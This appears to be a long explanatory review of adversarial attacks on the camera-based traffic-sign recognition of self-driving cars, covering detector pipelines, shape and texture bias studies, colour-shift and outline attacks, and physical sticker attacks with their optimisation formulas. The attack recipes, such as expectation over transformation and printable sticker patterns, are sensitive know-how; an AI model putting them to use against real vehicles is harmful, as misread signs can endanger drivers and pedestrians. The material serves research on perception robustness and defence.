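# Adversarial inputs built from common-sense cues against the vision systems of self-driving cars

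## How a car's cameras read signs, and what common-sense cues are

Traffic sign recognition (TSR), now a common feature in cars, is software that finds and reads road signs in camera images. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 use windscreen cameras for TSR. Neural networks trained on labelled pictures do most of the reading. A few stickers on a stop sign can make a network report a different sign, or none, even though drivers would still stop. An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately chosen or altered to make a trained network give a wrong output.

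Drivers can still read a sign with stickers on it because they recognise it by its shape, colour, lettering and setting, which are common-sense cues. A shadow, a leaf or faded paint on the sign hardly matters to them. A network may weigh the cues and these changes differently, and attackers exploit that difference.

### One frame, from the lens to the dashboard

A stop sign 200 metres away may cover as little as 10 by 10 pixels of a car's camera image, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a commercial-grade system at the chip maker Qualcomm. The image goes first to a detector, a network that searches the whole scene. For each object, the detector outputs a box, a label and a confidence score, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks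 on the perception of automated vehicles. The software normally discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. Some detectors find and label objects in one pass. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then label them, which is slower but tends to be more accurate.

In many systems, a classifier then receives the cropped image of a single sign and picks a label. Experiments that attack only the classifier start from an image that has already been cropped, so they don't show whether a detector would have found the sign in a street scene.

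Lazar and colleagues put several smaller checks at this point. One network estimates how much of the sign is hidden behind something else. Another sorts signs into readable, unreadable and seen from behind, and "unreadable" includes signs with motion blur or severe weathering. An attacker could in principle make a sign look worn enough to be dropped here, without any network mislabelling it. A relevance check then removes signs that belong to other roads and signs more than 100 metres away. At 30 metres per second, a car has about 3.3 seconds to react to a sign 100 metres away.

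Single frames are unreliable, so the software also links boxes from frame to frame. The gain is modest. On a test set the Qualcomm engineers chose for its difficult driving conditions, the detector alone found 73% of the signs, and 66% of its reports were correct. With their tracker, the figures were 74% and 71%. Most of the benefit therefore came from discarding brief false reports. Ordinary tracking keeps a lost object in memory for three seconds at most, according to Wang and colleagues, but some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, a design called spatial memorisation.

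When a car displays a sign to the driver depends on the type of sign. In the production cars that Wang and colleagues drove, a new speed limit appeared on the dashboard only when the car was halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit applies from there on. A stop sign has to appear earlier. People in the car can't see the network's frame-by-frame output, and an attack that disturbs many frames may still leave the display correct.

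### What a misread sign can cause

The usual scale of driving automation runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). In a car with driver assistance, a person is still driving. If the sign reader only feeds a display, a misread sign produces a wrong icon, which an attentive driver ignores. A misread sign is more dangerous when the car itself acts on it. Wang and colleagues list missed stops, speeding and unexpected emergency braking as consequences, and the driver has to notice and correct the action after it has begun.

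A driverless car has no human driver to catch a misread sign. Khan and colleagues describe its software as a chain of perception, planning and control, in which each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so an error in perception can affect braking. But these cars tend to carry more sensors. The Qualcomm system, for example, combines the camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and picks up the reflective coating on signs. A sticker that fools one camera network therefore may not fool the whole vehicle.

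In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at the supplier Bosch, name the steps that lead from a weakness in a network to a hazard on the road. In one example, a network misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch. The weakness is brittleness, meaning that a change that ought not to matter can completely change the network's output. The patch is the trigger, the missed sign is the wrong output, and the hazard is a car that does not stop. A wrong output doesn't always lead to a hazard. In another example, a network confuses an unfamiliar sign that requires stopping with a different sign that also requires stopping, so the car still behaves correctly. What the whole car displays or does is the system-level effect, and an experiment on a network alone does not measure it.

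### How signs carry their meaning

Road signs are unusually well suited to people who see them badly. Under Article 8 of the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), the treaty behind the signs of most European countries, each class of sign has its characteristic shapes and colours, and symbols take the place of words wherever possible. In the United States the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the standard. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) reserves the octagon for STOP, the downward-pointing triangle for YIELD and a sideways pennant for no-passing zones, and it gives prompt recognition as the reason for fixing shapes and colours. (A first revision followed in December 2025.)

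A stop sign conveys its meaning through its shape, colour and lettering, and a driver who can make out only one of these will usually still recognise it. Traffic lights also use more than one cue. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, red is at the top of a vertical signal, so drivers can identify it by position as well as colour. Pedestrian signals add a standing or walking figure. Setting is also a cue. Signs normally stand on the side of the road that matches the direction of traffic, and drivers don't have to obey a stop sign printed on an advertisement.

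Some signs have fewer redundant cues than others. US speed-limit signs are rectangular, a shape FHWA also uses for other regulatory signs, guide signs and some warning signs. Signs for 25 and 35 mph differ in only one digit, so neither a person nor a network can tell them apart by outline or colour. Speed-limit signs are therefore probably easier to corrupt than stop signs, at least when the aim is to make one limit read as another.

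The standards also determine which changes people can safely ignore. FHWA forbids colour gradients across the face of a sign, except in business logos, so a gradient on a stop sign comes from light, dirt or age and carries no message. Article 4 of the 1968 Convention commits states to prohibit attaching anything to a sign that is unrelated to it, and putting up boards that road users might confuse with signs. These two prohibitions cover many of the physical attacks that researchers have tried since.

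Early sign readers relied on the same cues that the standards prescribe. *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) traces this work to PROMETHEUS, a European programme with funding from Mercedes-Benz and other car makers. The software split the image into regions, proposed candidates by colour and shape, and followed each candidate for a few frames (usually four) before trying to recognise it. Programmers wrote the code that looked for a red border, whereas a learned network has no such explicit rule. Training strengthens the network's response to whatever in the pictures predicts the label, which may be the sign's outline or its fine surface pattern. Researchers call the tendency to rely on surface pattern texture bias.

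Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on signs from 14 European countries and tested it on signs from more than 60 countries, using identical sensors. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding signs and penalises false reports, was 0.55 on the European data and 0.38 on the wider set. Further training on the wider set raised the score there to 0.65, so the wider set was not simply harder. The result suggests that, even without an attacker, a detector can learn cues specific to the signs in its training pictures rather than cues common to all signs.

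### Two forms of adversarial input

The classical form is a matter of pixels. Take an image *x* and add a change *δ* to get a new image *x′* = *x* + *δ*. The rule is that the size of the change, ‖*δ*‖, must not exceed a small budget *ε*. Under the most common way of measuring size, this means that no single pixel may shift by more than *ε*. Within the budget, the attacker looks for a change that makes the network wrong. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the best-known recipe:

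*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*g*(*x*))

Here *g* measures how wrong the network is, and the gradient ∇*g* shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the error. Every pixel then moves by the full budget in the direction that increases it. The change to any one pixel is invisible, but an image has many pixels and the effects add up inside the network. Stronger versions take many small steps and bring the image back within the budget after each one. An attack is targeted if it aims at one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

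Attacks that rely on tiny shifts of brightness are hard to carry out on a road. An attacker who cannot break into the car has to change the sign itself, and printing, distance and weather wipe out most of these shifts. Researchers limit the size of the change so that people will not notice it, but drivers can notice a change and still read the sign correctly, as they do when they stop at a stop sign with graffiti on it.

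A semantic adversarial input changes meaningful properties, such as colour or wear, with no limit on how many pixels change. Its definition compares the network's answer, *f*, with the answer people give, *h*. The two agree on an ordinary sign *x*, and the attacker tries to produce an altered object *x′* on which they differ. The attacker can do this in two ways.

One way to make an adversarial input is to change what people disregard and keep what they rely on. For example, a stop sign keeps its outline, its red color and the word STOP, but a shadow, stain or sticker is added. People's answer stays the same, *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*), but the network's answer changes. The other way is to remove what people rely on and keep what the network responds to, such as a surface pattern without the octagon or the lettering. The network's answer stays the same, *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), but people no longer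 see a sign, or see a different one.

The classical condition is easy to check because a computer can measure the size of a change. Checking the semantic condition requires asking people, and a study that doesn't ask them has only assumed that this condition holds, which is half of its result.

### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

Three outcomes are common. In a hiding attack, the system fails to detect a real sign or object, typically because the confidence score falls below the threshold. In an appearing attack, it detects something that is not there. In a misclassification, it puts the box in the right place but gives it the wrong label. Attackers who alter the parts of a real sign that people disregard usually aim for hiding or misclassification, while an object without the cues people rely on is a natural way to carry out an appearing attack.

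Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's internals, including the gradients needed for the formula above, while a black-box attacker does not. Yan and Yin distinguish black-box attackers who can query a system and see its scores from those who see only its final answer. Both kinds of access are hard to get with production cars, because manufacturers keep the software closed and the dashboard shows very little of the system's output. That leaves transfer, in which the attacker builds the input against a publicly available network and hopes that it also fools the one in the car. Wang and colleagues regard this as the most realistic setting for commercial systems. A white-box result gives a rough upper limit on an attack's success, but it doesn't predict how well someone without access to the network would do.

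### Why "50% success" can mean 0% or 100%

An attack success rate is the share of frames, trials or drives in which the attack had its intended effect, and it can differ greatly depending on which of these a study counts. Suppose a camera takes 100 frames of a stop sign as the car approaches, and a sticker hides the sign in the last 50. The success rate per frame is 50%. But the detector found the sign in the first 50 frames, so if the car keeps the sign in memory until it has passed, the stop icon appears on every drive and the success rate per drive is 0%. If a poster instead produces a false stop sign in 50 of 100 frames, the rate per frame is again 50%, but one run of detections is enough to put the false sign into memory, so the rate per drive is 100%.

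Wang and colleagues calculate how a car's memory for signs affects an attack's chance of success. They divide the car's approach to a sign into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise the sign. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *p*, a hiding attack must succeed in all of them, which has probability *p*^*m*. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *p* = 0.5 and five stretches, that is about 3% for hiding and 97% for appearing.

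These figures are probably too extreme. The multiplication assumes that the stretches are independent, but the sticker and the sunlight stay the same throughout, so an attack that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next. If the result were the same in every stretch, both rates would go back to 50%. The direction of the gap still holds for any car with this kind of memory.

### Which evidence answers which question

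Khan and colleagues sort the studies they review by whether the test took place in simulation, on stored data or in the real world, and they list limited real-world testing as one of the field's main gaps. Computer experiments on stored images can show which cues a network's output depends on, because the experimenter can change one cue and keep the others fixed. Tests with printed signs and a real camera show whether an effect persists as distance, angle and light change. Attackers prepare for these changes by optimising the average effect over many conditions, a method called expectation over transformation. Only tests with human participants can establish that people still read the altered sign correctly.

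Simulated driving shows whether a wrong output changes what the car does, but the simulated world is simplified and the system tested is usually a research system rather than a commercial one. Tests on production cars show whether an attack works on a real product, but generally not why, because the software is closed. Records of deployed systems misreading things with no attacker present give some idea of how much of the problem is general brittleness. Some defences check a sign's shape and colour, while others change the network itself through adversarial training (training on adversarial inputs with their correct labels). The most important test for both is an adaptive attack, whose designer knows the defence and has built the input to beat it.

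## Computer experiments on the cues that networks use

A computer can give a picture of a cat the skin of an elephant, and a researcher can then check which animal a network reports. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* on four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over an image and combine the responses layer by layer. All four had learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The experiment is the main evidence for texture bias, and most researchers in later work on the subject have either reused or disputed it.

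### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories, such as cats, cars and bottles, and 48 pictures of surfaces, such as fur. They kept only pictures that all four networks labelled correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to produce 1,280 images. In most of these, the outline matched one category and the texture matched another. ResNet-50, a CNN design from 2015, labelled an unaltered picture of a cat "tabby cat" with 71% confidence. It labelled the same cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

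People saw the same images in a laboratory for 300 milliseconds each and clicked on one of the 16 categories. They were told that no answer was right or wrong. Of the answers that matched either the outline or the texture, 95.9% of people's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the outline. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet).

Shape bias is the share of outline answers among those that matched either the outline or the texture, so it leaves out every answer that matched neither. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that 11.7% of the answers from its own ResNet-50 matched the outline, 48.4% matched the texture, and about 40% matched neither. The network's shape bias is therefore 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. Geirhos and colleagues also note that many of the images seemed hard for people.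 The gap between people and networks is too wide for this difficulty to explain.

It is also unclear how texture bias applies to road signs. Geirhos and colleagues use "texture" to mean a region that looks statistically the same throughout, such as fur or a wall of bottles. A clean sign has flat colour and lettering and hardly any texture in this sense, and none of the 16 categories is a sign. The result is most relevant to the texture that dirt, stickers or a printed pattern might add to a sign.

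### Where the bias comes from

A network can do well on ImageNet without using outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested CNNs that can't combine information across more than a small patch of the image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, against 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. They then repainted all of ImageNet, giving each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested the small-patch network on these pictures, its score fell to 10.0%. They also tested ResNet-50s on images whose outline and texture came from different classes. Training on the repainted pictures instead of the original photographs raised the share of answers that matched the outline from 22% to 81%, and since the architecture was the same, the difference came from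 the training pictures.

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter. They trained networks to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture), and the networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. AlexNet also needed fewer examples and less training time to learn the large letter.

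The way engineers prepare training pictures affects which cues a network uses. The standard recipe cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which often destroys the outline but leaves the texture. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Random colour changes, blur and noise also raised it. With all three, larger crops and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Even this network matched the outline on only 38.3% of all the cue-conflict images.

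Hermann and colleagues could also extract more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflected, so the network represented the outline but gave it little weight. That is somewhat encouraging for engineers, because changing how much a network relies on a cue is easier than teaching it something it can't represent. But the training recipe needs care with road signs, because random colour changes teach a network to disregard colour, which is a deliberate part of a sign's design.

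### Texture and setting in unaltered photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, object that in artificial cue-conflict images texture covers the whole picture and researchers decide in advance which textures to try. They propose a measure for ordinary photographs. They fed a network pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which object labels it gave. It gave object labels with over 96% confidence to more than 25,000 of these pictures, though none of them showed an object. The researchers then inferred the texture of a real photograph by comparing the network's output for it with the outputs for the texture pictures. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the usual texture of their class and photographs with another texture.

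Their most striking result concerns natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that networks mislabel with high confidence. Over 90% of them had a texture that was not the dominant one for their true class. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method infers the texture from the network's own output. If a network mislabels a lizard as a honeycomb, its output will resemble its output for honeycomb textures more or less by construction. Ten graduate students choosing among four options agreed with the inferred texture in 61% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing, but they judged ordinary ImageNet photographs, not the mislabelled ones.

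Detectors make confident mistakes of the same kind. In *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), Lau, Kim and colleagues ran the detector EfficientDet-D7 on a large public photo collection and gathered errors it made with a confidence above 0.8. Annotators removed blurred, half-hidden and wrongly labelled objects, which left 7,934 photographs. The detector's average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 53.4 on a standard test set and 13.6 on these photographs.

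Choosing the photographs from the detector's own errors exaggerates that fall. Detectors whose errors played no part in the selection also did worse, though by less. Mask R-CNN dropped from 37.9 to 15.2 and Faster R-CNN from 21.2 to 13.5. Many of the objects, such as a shark labelled as an aeroplane, were not in any of the 80 categories the detectors had learned. When Lau and colleagues stopped counting these as errors, EfficientDet-D7 scored 26.6, still half its normal result.

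Lau and colleagues also altered the photographs to find out which cues the detectors were using. When they swapped patches inside an object's bounding box until the object's shape was barely recognisable, EfficientDet-D7's confidence fell only modestly. When they cut objects out and put them in front of a beach, a forest or the sky, Mask R-CNN's confidence hardly changed. A detector that disregards the background can usefully find a car in unusual surroundings, but it will also find an aeroplane under water, and nothing in these results suggests that it would ignore a stop sign on an advertisement.

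### Shifting every colour at once

It is easy to change colour across a whole image without changing the outlines. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hosseini and Poovendran started from the observation that people name things by shape more than by colour, and would still call a blue frog a frog. The researchers therefore made semantic adversarial inputs by changing colour alone.

Image files usually store each pixel as an amount of red, green and blue. The attack first converts the pixel to hue, saturation and value, each between 0 and 1. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, with red at 0, green at 1/3, blue at 2/3 and red again at 1. Saturation is vividness, and at 0 the pixel is grey, black or white. Value is the largest of the three colour amounts and stands in for brightness. The attack then picks one number *d* for hue and one number *s* for saturation and applies them to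 every pixel in the image:

*H′* = (*H* + *d*) mod 1

*S′* = min(max(*S* + *s*, 0), 1)

*V′* = *V*

"Mod 1" means that a hue past 1 starts again from 0. The second line keeps saturation between 0 and 1.

Suppose a red pixel on a stop sign has 0.8 red, 0.1 green and 0.1 blue. Its value is 0.8, its saturation is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.875, and its hue is 0. With *d* = 1/3 and *s* = 0, the hue becomes 1/3 while the saturation and value stay the same, which gives a pixel with 0.1 red, 0.8 green and 0.1 blue. A white pixel in the lettering has a saturation of 0, so changing its hue has no effect. The sign becomes a green octagon with the word STOP still in white and every edge in the same place. Two of the red pixel's three colour amounts have changed by 0.7, whereas the classical attack on small images like those in this experiment usually changes each amount by at most about 0.03.

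The attack tries random pairs of *d* and *s*, up to 1,000 per image, and stops at the first wrong label. It starts by changing only the hue and gradually allows larger saturation shifts. It is a black-box attack because it uses only the network's labels, but it can need up to 1,000 of them for one image, and an attacker can't get that many from a passing car.

Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cars, ships and frogs. VGG16's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. They also attacked a network that adversarial training had made somewhat resistant to small pixel changes. This resistance gave almost no protection against the attack's large, uniform change, and accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4% according to their table of results (their introduction gives 8.6%).

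The 5.7% accuracy is a worst case, since an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly on all 1,000 tries. Making the network output one particular wrong label was harder than causing just any wrong label, and succeeded in 35.4% of attempts. A single random change of hue fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of the images, which is a better guide to what odd lighting or a badly printed sign might do by accident.

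The researchers ran no test with participants, so the claim that people still recognise the objects is their own judgement. It is plausible for frogs and trucks but less certain for road signs, because colour is part of what they mean. The hue shift of 1/3 that makes the octagon green also turns a red traffic light green, leaving position as the only cue. A network that then reports a green light has arguably made no mistake, in which case the image isn't an adversarial input. The stop sign keeps its outline and word, so most drivers would probably still stop, though only a test with drivers could confirm this. The shift keeps value constant, but green looks brighter than red at the same value, so the white letters stand out less. A pure change of hue doesn't affect a black-and-white speed-limit sign, only its surroundings.

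The obvious remedy, training on colour-shifted pictures as well as normal ones, has the same difficulty. When Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 this way, its accuracy under attack rose to 69.1%, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.9%. Such a network has learned that colour is a poor guide to the label, which is reasonable for trucks but would be a serious defect in a network that reads traffic lights.

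### Attacking the outline

In *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that changing an object's outline can make a detector miss people and vehicles, which would be surprising if networks relied so heavily on texture. Their attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. The limit was 5% of the object's area on COCO, a general collection of photographs, and 10% on Cityscapes and BDD100K, two collections of street scenes for automated-driving research.

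They chose the outline after measuring where changes do the most damage. On all nine detectors they tested, noise on the outline contributed more to the attack than the same noise inside or outside the object. The margin was sometimes tiny. For YOLOv3, the outline scored 31.05 and the inside 30.72, while for Faster R-CNN the scores were 26.77 and 23.46.

The attack first finds an object's outline with a segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. It then adjusts the colours of the outline pixels step by step, following the detector's gradients, until the detector classifies the object as background. If that fails, it also moves some of the chosen pixels to better places near the outline. The attack is white-box because it uses the detector's gradients.

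Zhang and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN found 98.3% of the people in untouched COCO photographs, 9.7% after the attack on the fixed outline, and 2.0% once the attack could also move pixels. For DETR, a transformer-based detector that can relate distant parts of an image, the figures were 99.6%, 25.3% and 5.2%. With a square patch of the same area, Faster R-CNN still found 85.0% and DETR 94.5%.

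The tests on street scenes targeted 1,000 people and vehicles from each collection. With the fixed outline, detection rates ranged from 0.2% to 55.6%, depending on the detector. Moving the pixels brought every rate down to 31.8% or less. The most resistant detector on both collections was a Mask R-CNN that used the Swin transformer to extract features.

These results only partly show that detectors recognise things by shape. An outline spreads the altered pixels around the whole object, whereas a square patch keeps them in one place, and spreading them helps by itself. A simple grid of the same area, which ignored the person's outline, cut Faster R-CNN's rate on COCO to 28.3%. Attacks that could pick scattered pixels anywhere often did as well as the fixed outline or better. Still, the outline beat every other ready-made pattern in most comparisons, so its shape probably has some extra effect.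 One possible reason is that a detector has to place a box around the object as well as name it, and the edges of the box follow the object's outline. The patch-swapping test of Lau and colleagues mainly concerned the label. A detector could well use outlines to find an object and texture to name it, though neither experiment tests this directly.

The attack transfers poorly to other detectors. Zhang and colleagues prepared outlines against three detectors together and tested them on fifteen others. On average, those fifteen found about 94% of the objects in untouched pictures and about 72% after the attack, with a range from 53% to 94%. The changes were purely digital. The attack fits each outline to one photograph, pixel by pixel, and the targets were people and vehicles, whose outlines change from frame to frame as they move. A rigid sign with a simple outline would be easier to prepare,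 but Zhang and colleagues did not report separate results for signs.

### Whether more shape bias makes a network more robust

A network might be harder to fool if it relied on shape as people do, and results from Geirhos and colleagues support this. Their ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures coped better than an ordinary one with noise, changed contrast and every other distortion they tried except blur, although its training had included none of these distortions. A Faster R-CNN detector also improved, from 70.7 to 75.1 in average precision, when it was built on a network trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures.

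Adversarial training appears at first to fit the same pattern. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three CNN designs with adversarially trained versions of the same designs. In cue conflicts, the ordinary networks chose the answer that matched the outline about 25% of the time, and the adversarially trained ones about 67%. The training was meant to make the networks resist small pixel changes, and their greater attention to shape was a side effect.

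Repainting a picture makes texture useless, but it also makes the training pictures far more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated these two effects. They trained a small network on edge maps, which are drawings of an image's contours with the texture removed. They also tried several mixtures of edge maps, photographs and painting styles. Each network then trained on the pictures from its first stage and ordinary photographs together. They counted the answers that matched the outline on 100 cue-conflict images and measured accuracy on photographs with simulated noise, blur, frost and similar damage.

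| What the network trained on | Outline answers out of 100 | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 11 | 64.7% |
| Photographs in painting styles | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Edge maps in painting styles | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then photographs in painting styles | 62 | 71.6% |
| Painted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues found that training networks on edge maps raised their shape bias fourfold but did not make them more robust to accidental image damage. The most robust network had a fairly low shape bias. They conclude that varied styles in the training images produce the robustness and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. Their main experiment covers only 20 classes, but they report that the finding extends to 200 classes and to larger networks. They did not test the networks against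 an attacker.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this reading. On the same kinds of simulated damage, adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy from 35% to 45% but lowered GoogLeNet's from 58% to 39% and ResNet-50's from 57% to 49%. The stronger shape bias from this training helped on silhouettes, where ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 4% to 22%. It therefore helps when an image contains little except shape, but most damage to a road sign doesn't reduce the sign to its shape.

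Adversarially trained networks also rely more on colour, which may help explain why a colour shift defeats them. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) replaced every pixel in an image with the image's average colour, which removed all shape and texture. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, an ordinary network scored 8.0% and adversarially trained ones scored between 15.6% and 17.6%. The effect was very small on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.26% and adversarially trained versions scored at most 0.43%.

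Their other test, which is closer to something that could happen on a road, put a thin frame of a single colour around each picture. On ImageNet, a frame 5 pixels wide covers less than 9% of the image and hides almost nothing, yet it reduced accuracy more than twice as much in adversarially trained networks as in ordinary ones. Carletti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces the number of distinct features a network can use, leaving it to rely on simple ones such as colour. Many road signs have coloured borders, so a network that reacts this strongly to a frame would be a poor choice for reading them, but none of these studies tested the frames on signs.

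### Newer architectures

Nearly all the percentages above come from CNNs designed between 2012 and 2016, so they shouldn't be taken as figures for the networks in a 2026 car. The evidence on transformers is mixed. Hermann and colleagues reported in 2019 that replacing convolution with attention, the core operation of transformers, had little effect on texture bias. In the 2023 outline attack, Mask R-CNN was harder to fool when it used Swin, a transformer, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to Swin's wider view of the image. But two later variants of DETR, a transformer-based detector, were easier to fool than DETR itself.

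*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) looks for a way to raise shape bias through the pooling step, in which a CNN condenses neighbouring responses into one. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) presents an attack that learns which regions of an image to disturb, without an outline supplied in advance. These regions often coincide with the objects, and for the same image they can differ from one detector to another.

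## Experiments with altered signs and objects in front of a camera

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs and drove towards them with a camera on the windscreen. The detector almost always recognised the signs, so having to alter a physical sign rather than an image file seemed to protect well against attackers. Within about a year, other groups had printed signs that fooled a classifier or a detector in footage from a moving car.

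### What distance does to a printed pattern

Lu and colleagues attacked YOLO, a one-pass object detector. They altered photographs of stop signs with the gradient-sign formula and two stronger methods, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those made with the most damaging method. The attack had almost no effect at 1.5 metres, where YOLO found 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones.

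This is probably because a camera averages fine detail. The gradient-sign formula may brighten one image pixel and darken its neighbour by the same amount, and Lu and colleagues let it shift each by 51 on a scale from 0 to 255. A camera close to the sign records the +51 and the −51 separately. From further away, one camera pixel covers both image pixels and the changes cancel out.

For the driving test, the researchers fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and ran YOLO in the car on two frames per second. YOLO rarely misread an altered sign. On one approach it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, so a car that takes a majority vote over recent frames would still have stopped.

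The experiment could show only that the methods of the time failed. Lu and colleagues had computed each pattern for one photograph and hadn't tried to make it work from other viewpoints. YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so an attack had little room to lower detection further. One result, however, suggested that an attack could work. Patterns computed against a sign classifier were coarser, and YOLO found only 7% of one set of these prints at 1.5 metres, compared with 30% of the matching unaltered ones. The researchers left open whether anyone could build an input that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions.

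### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, offered a way to do this in the same month. Their method, expectation over transformation, treats distance, angle and lighting as part of the problem that the attacker's computer has to solve. It looks for the altered image *x′* that maximises

E[ log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) ]

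Here *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness, and *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) is the probability that the network gives to the attacker's chosen label *y* after that transformation. The second term, *d*, measures how different the altered and original images look from the same view, and *λ* sets how much that difference counts. E is the average over all the transformations.

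At each step, the computer draws a batch of random views, calculates how the image should change to raise the score in each, and changes the image in the average direction. A change that raises the score in a close view but lowers it in a distant one cancels out. For a solid object, *t* includes rendering it from some camera position, so the attacker can optimise the colours on the object's surface.

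Athalye and colleagues tested this on Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They altered 1,000 photographs to make the network give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then put each photograph through 1,000 random transformations. On average, the network gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. They then had an altered turtle and an altered baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. It had recognised unaltered copies of both objects every time.

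To work across a wider range of views, an attack has to change the object more. The turtle's attackers could use a visible pattern because a toy turtle's shell can look like anything. A stop sign has a fixed design, so a large change is easier to notice, though drivers may not care.

### The sticker attack

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set out to alter a real, full-size stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit. They wanted drivers to take the change for ordinary graffiti. Their method looks for the change *δ* that minimises

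*λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖ + NPS + E[ *J*( *f*(*x* + *T*(*M* · *δ*)), *y* ) ]

The last term steers the network *f* toward the attacker's label *y*. It uses a loss *J* that gets smaller as the network's output gets closer to *y*. The method averages this loss over many pictures *x* of the sign. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are copies that a computer has cropped, brightened or distorted. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they thought purely synthetic views would miss some physical effects. *T* turns and scales the change to fit the sign in each picture.

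*M* is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that confines the change to certain parts of the sign. Without it, the method would also alter the trees and sky behind the sign, which the attacker can't control. The mask can take the shape of graffiti, and its position affects how well the attack works. The term *λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖ keeps the change small by penalizing its size, whereas the classical attack sets a strict limit.

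The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours in a digital pattern that a printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances from that colour to every printable colour. Suppose a printer could make only two greys, 0.1 and 0.9. A pattern that uses 0.9 scores 0.8 × 0 = 0, so there is no penalty. A pattern that uses 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the method shifts it towards a printable grey.

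Eykholt and colleagues trained two road-sign classifiers and ran white-box attacks on both. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. The researchers trained GTSRB-CNN on a German collection after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and it reached 95.7% accuracy.

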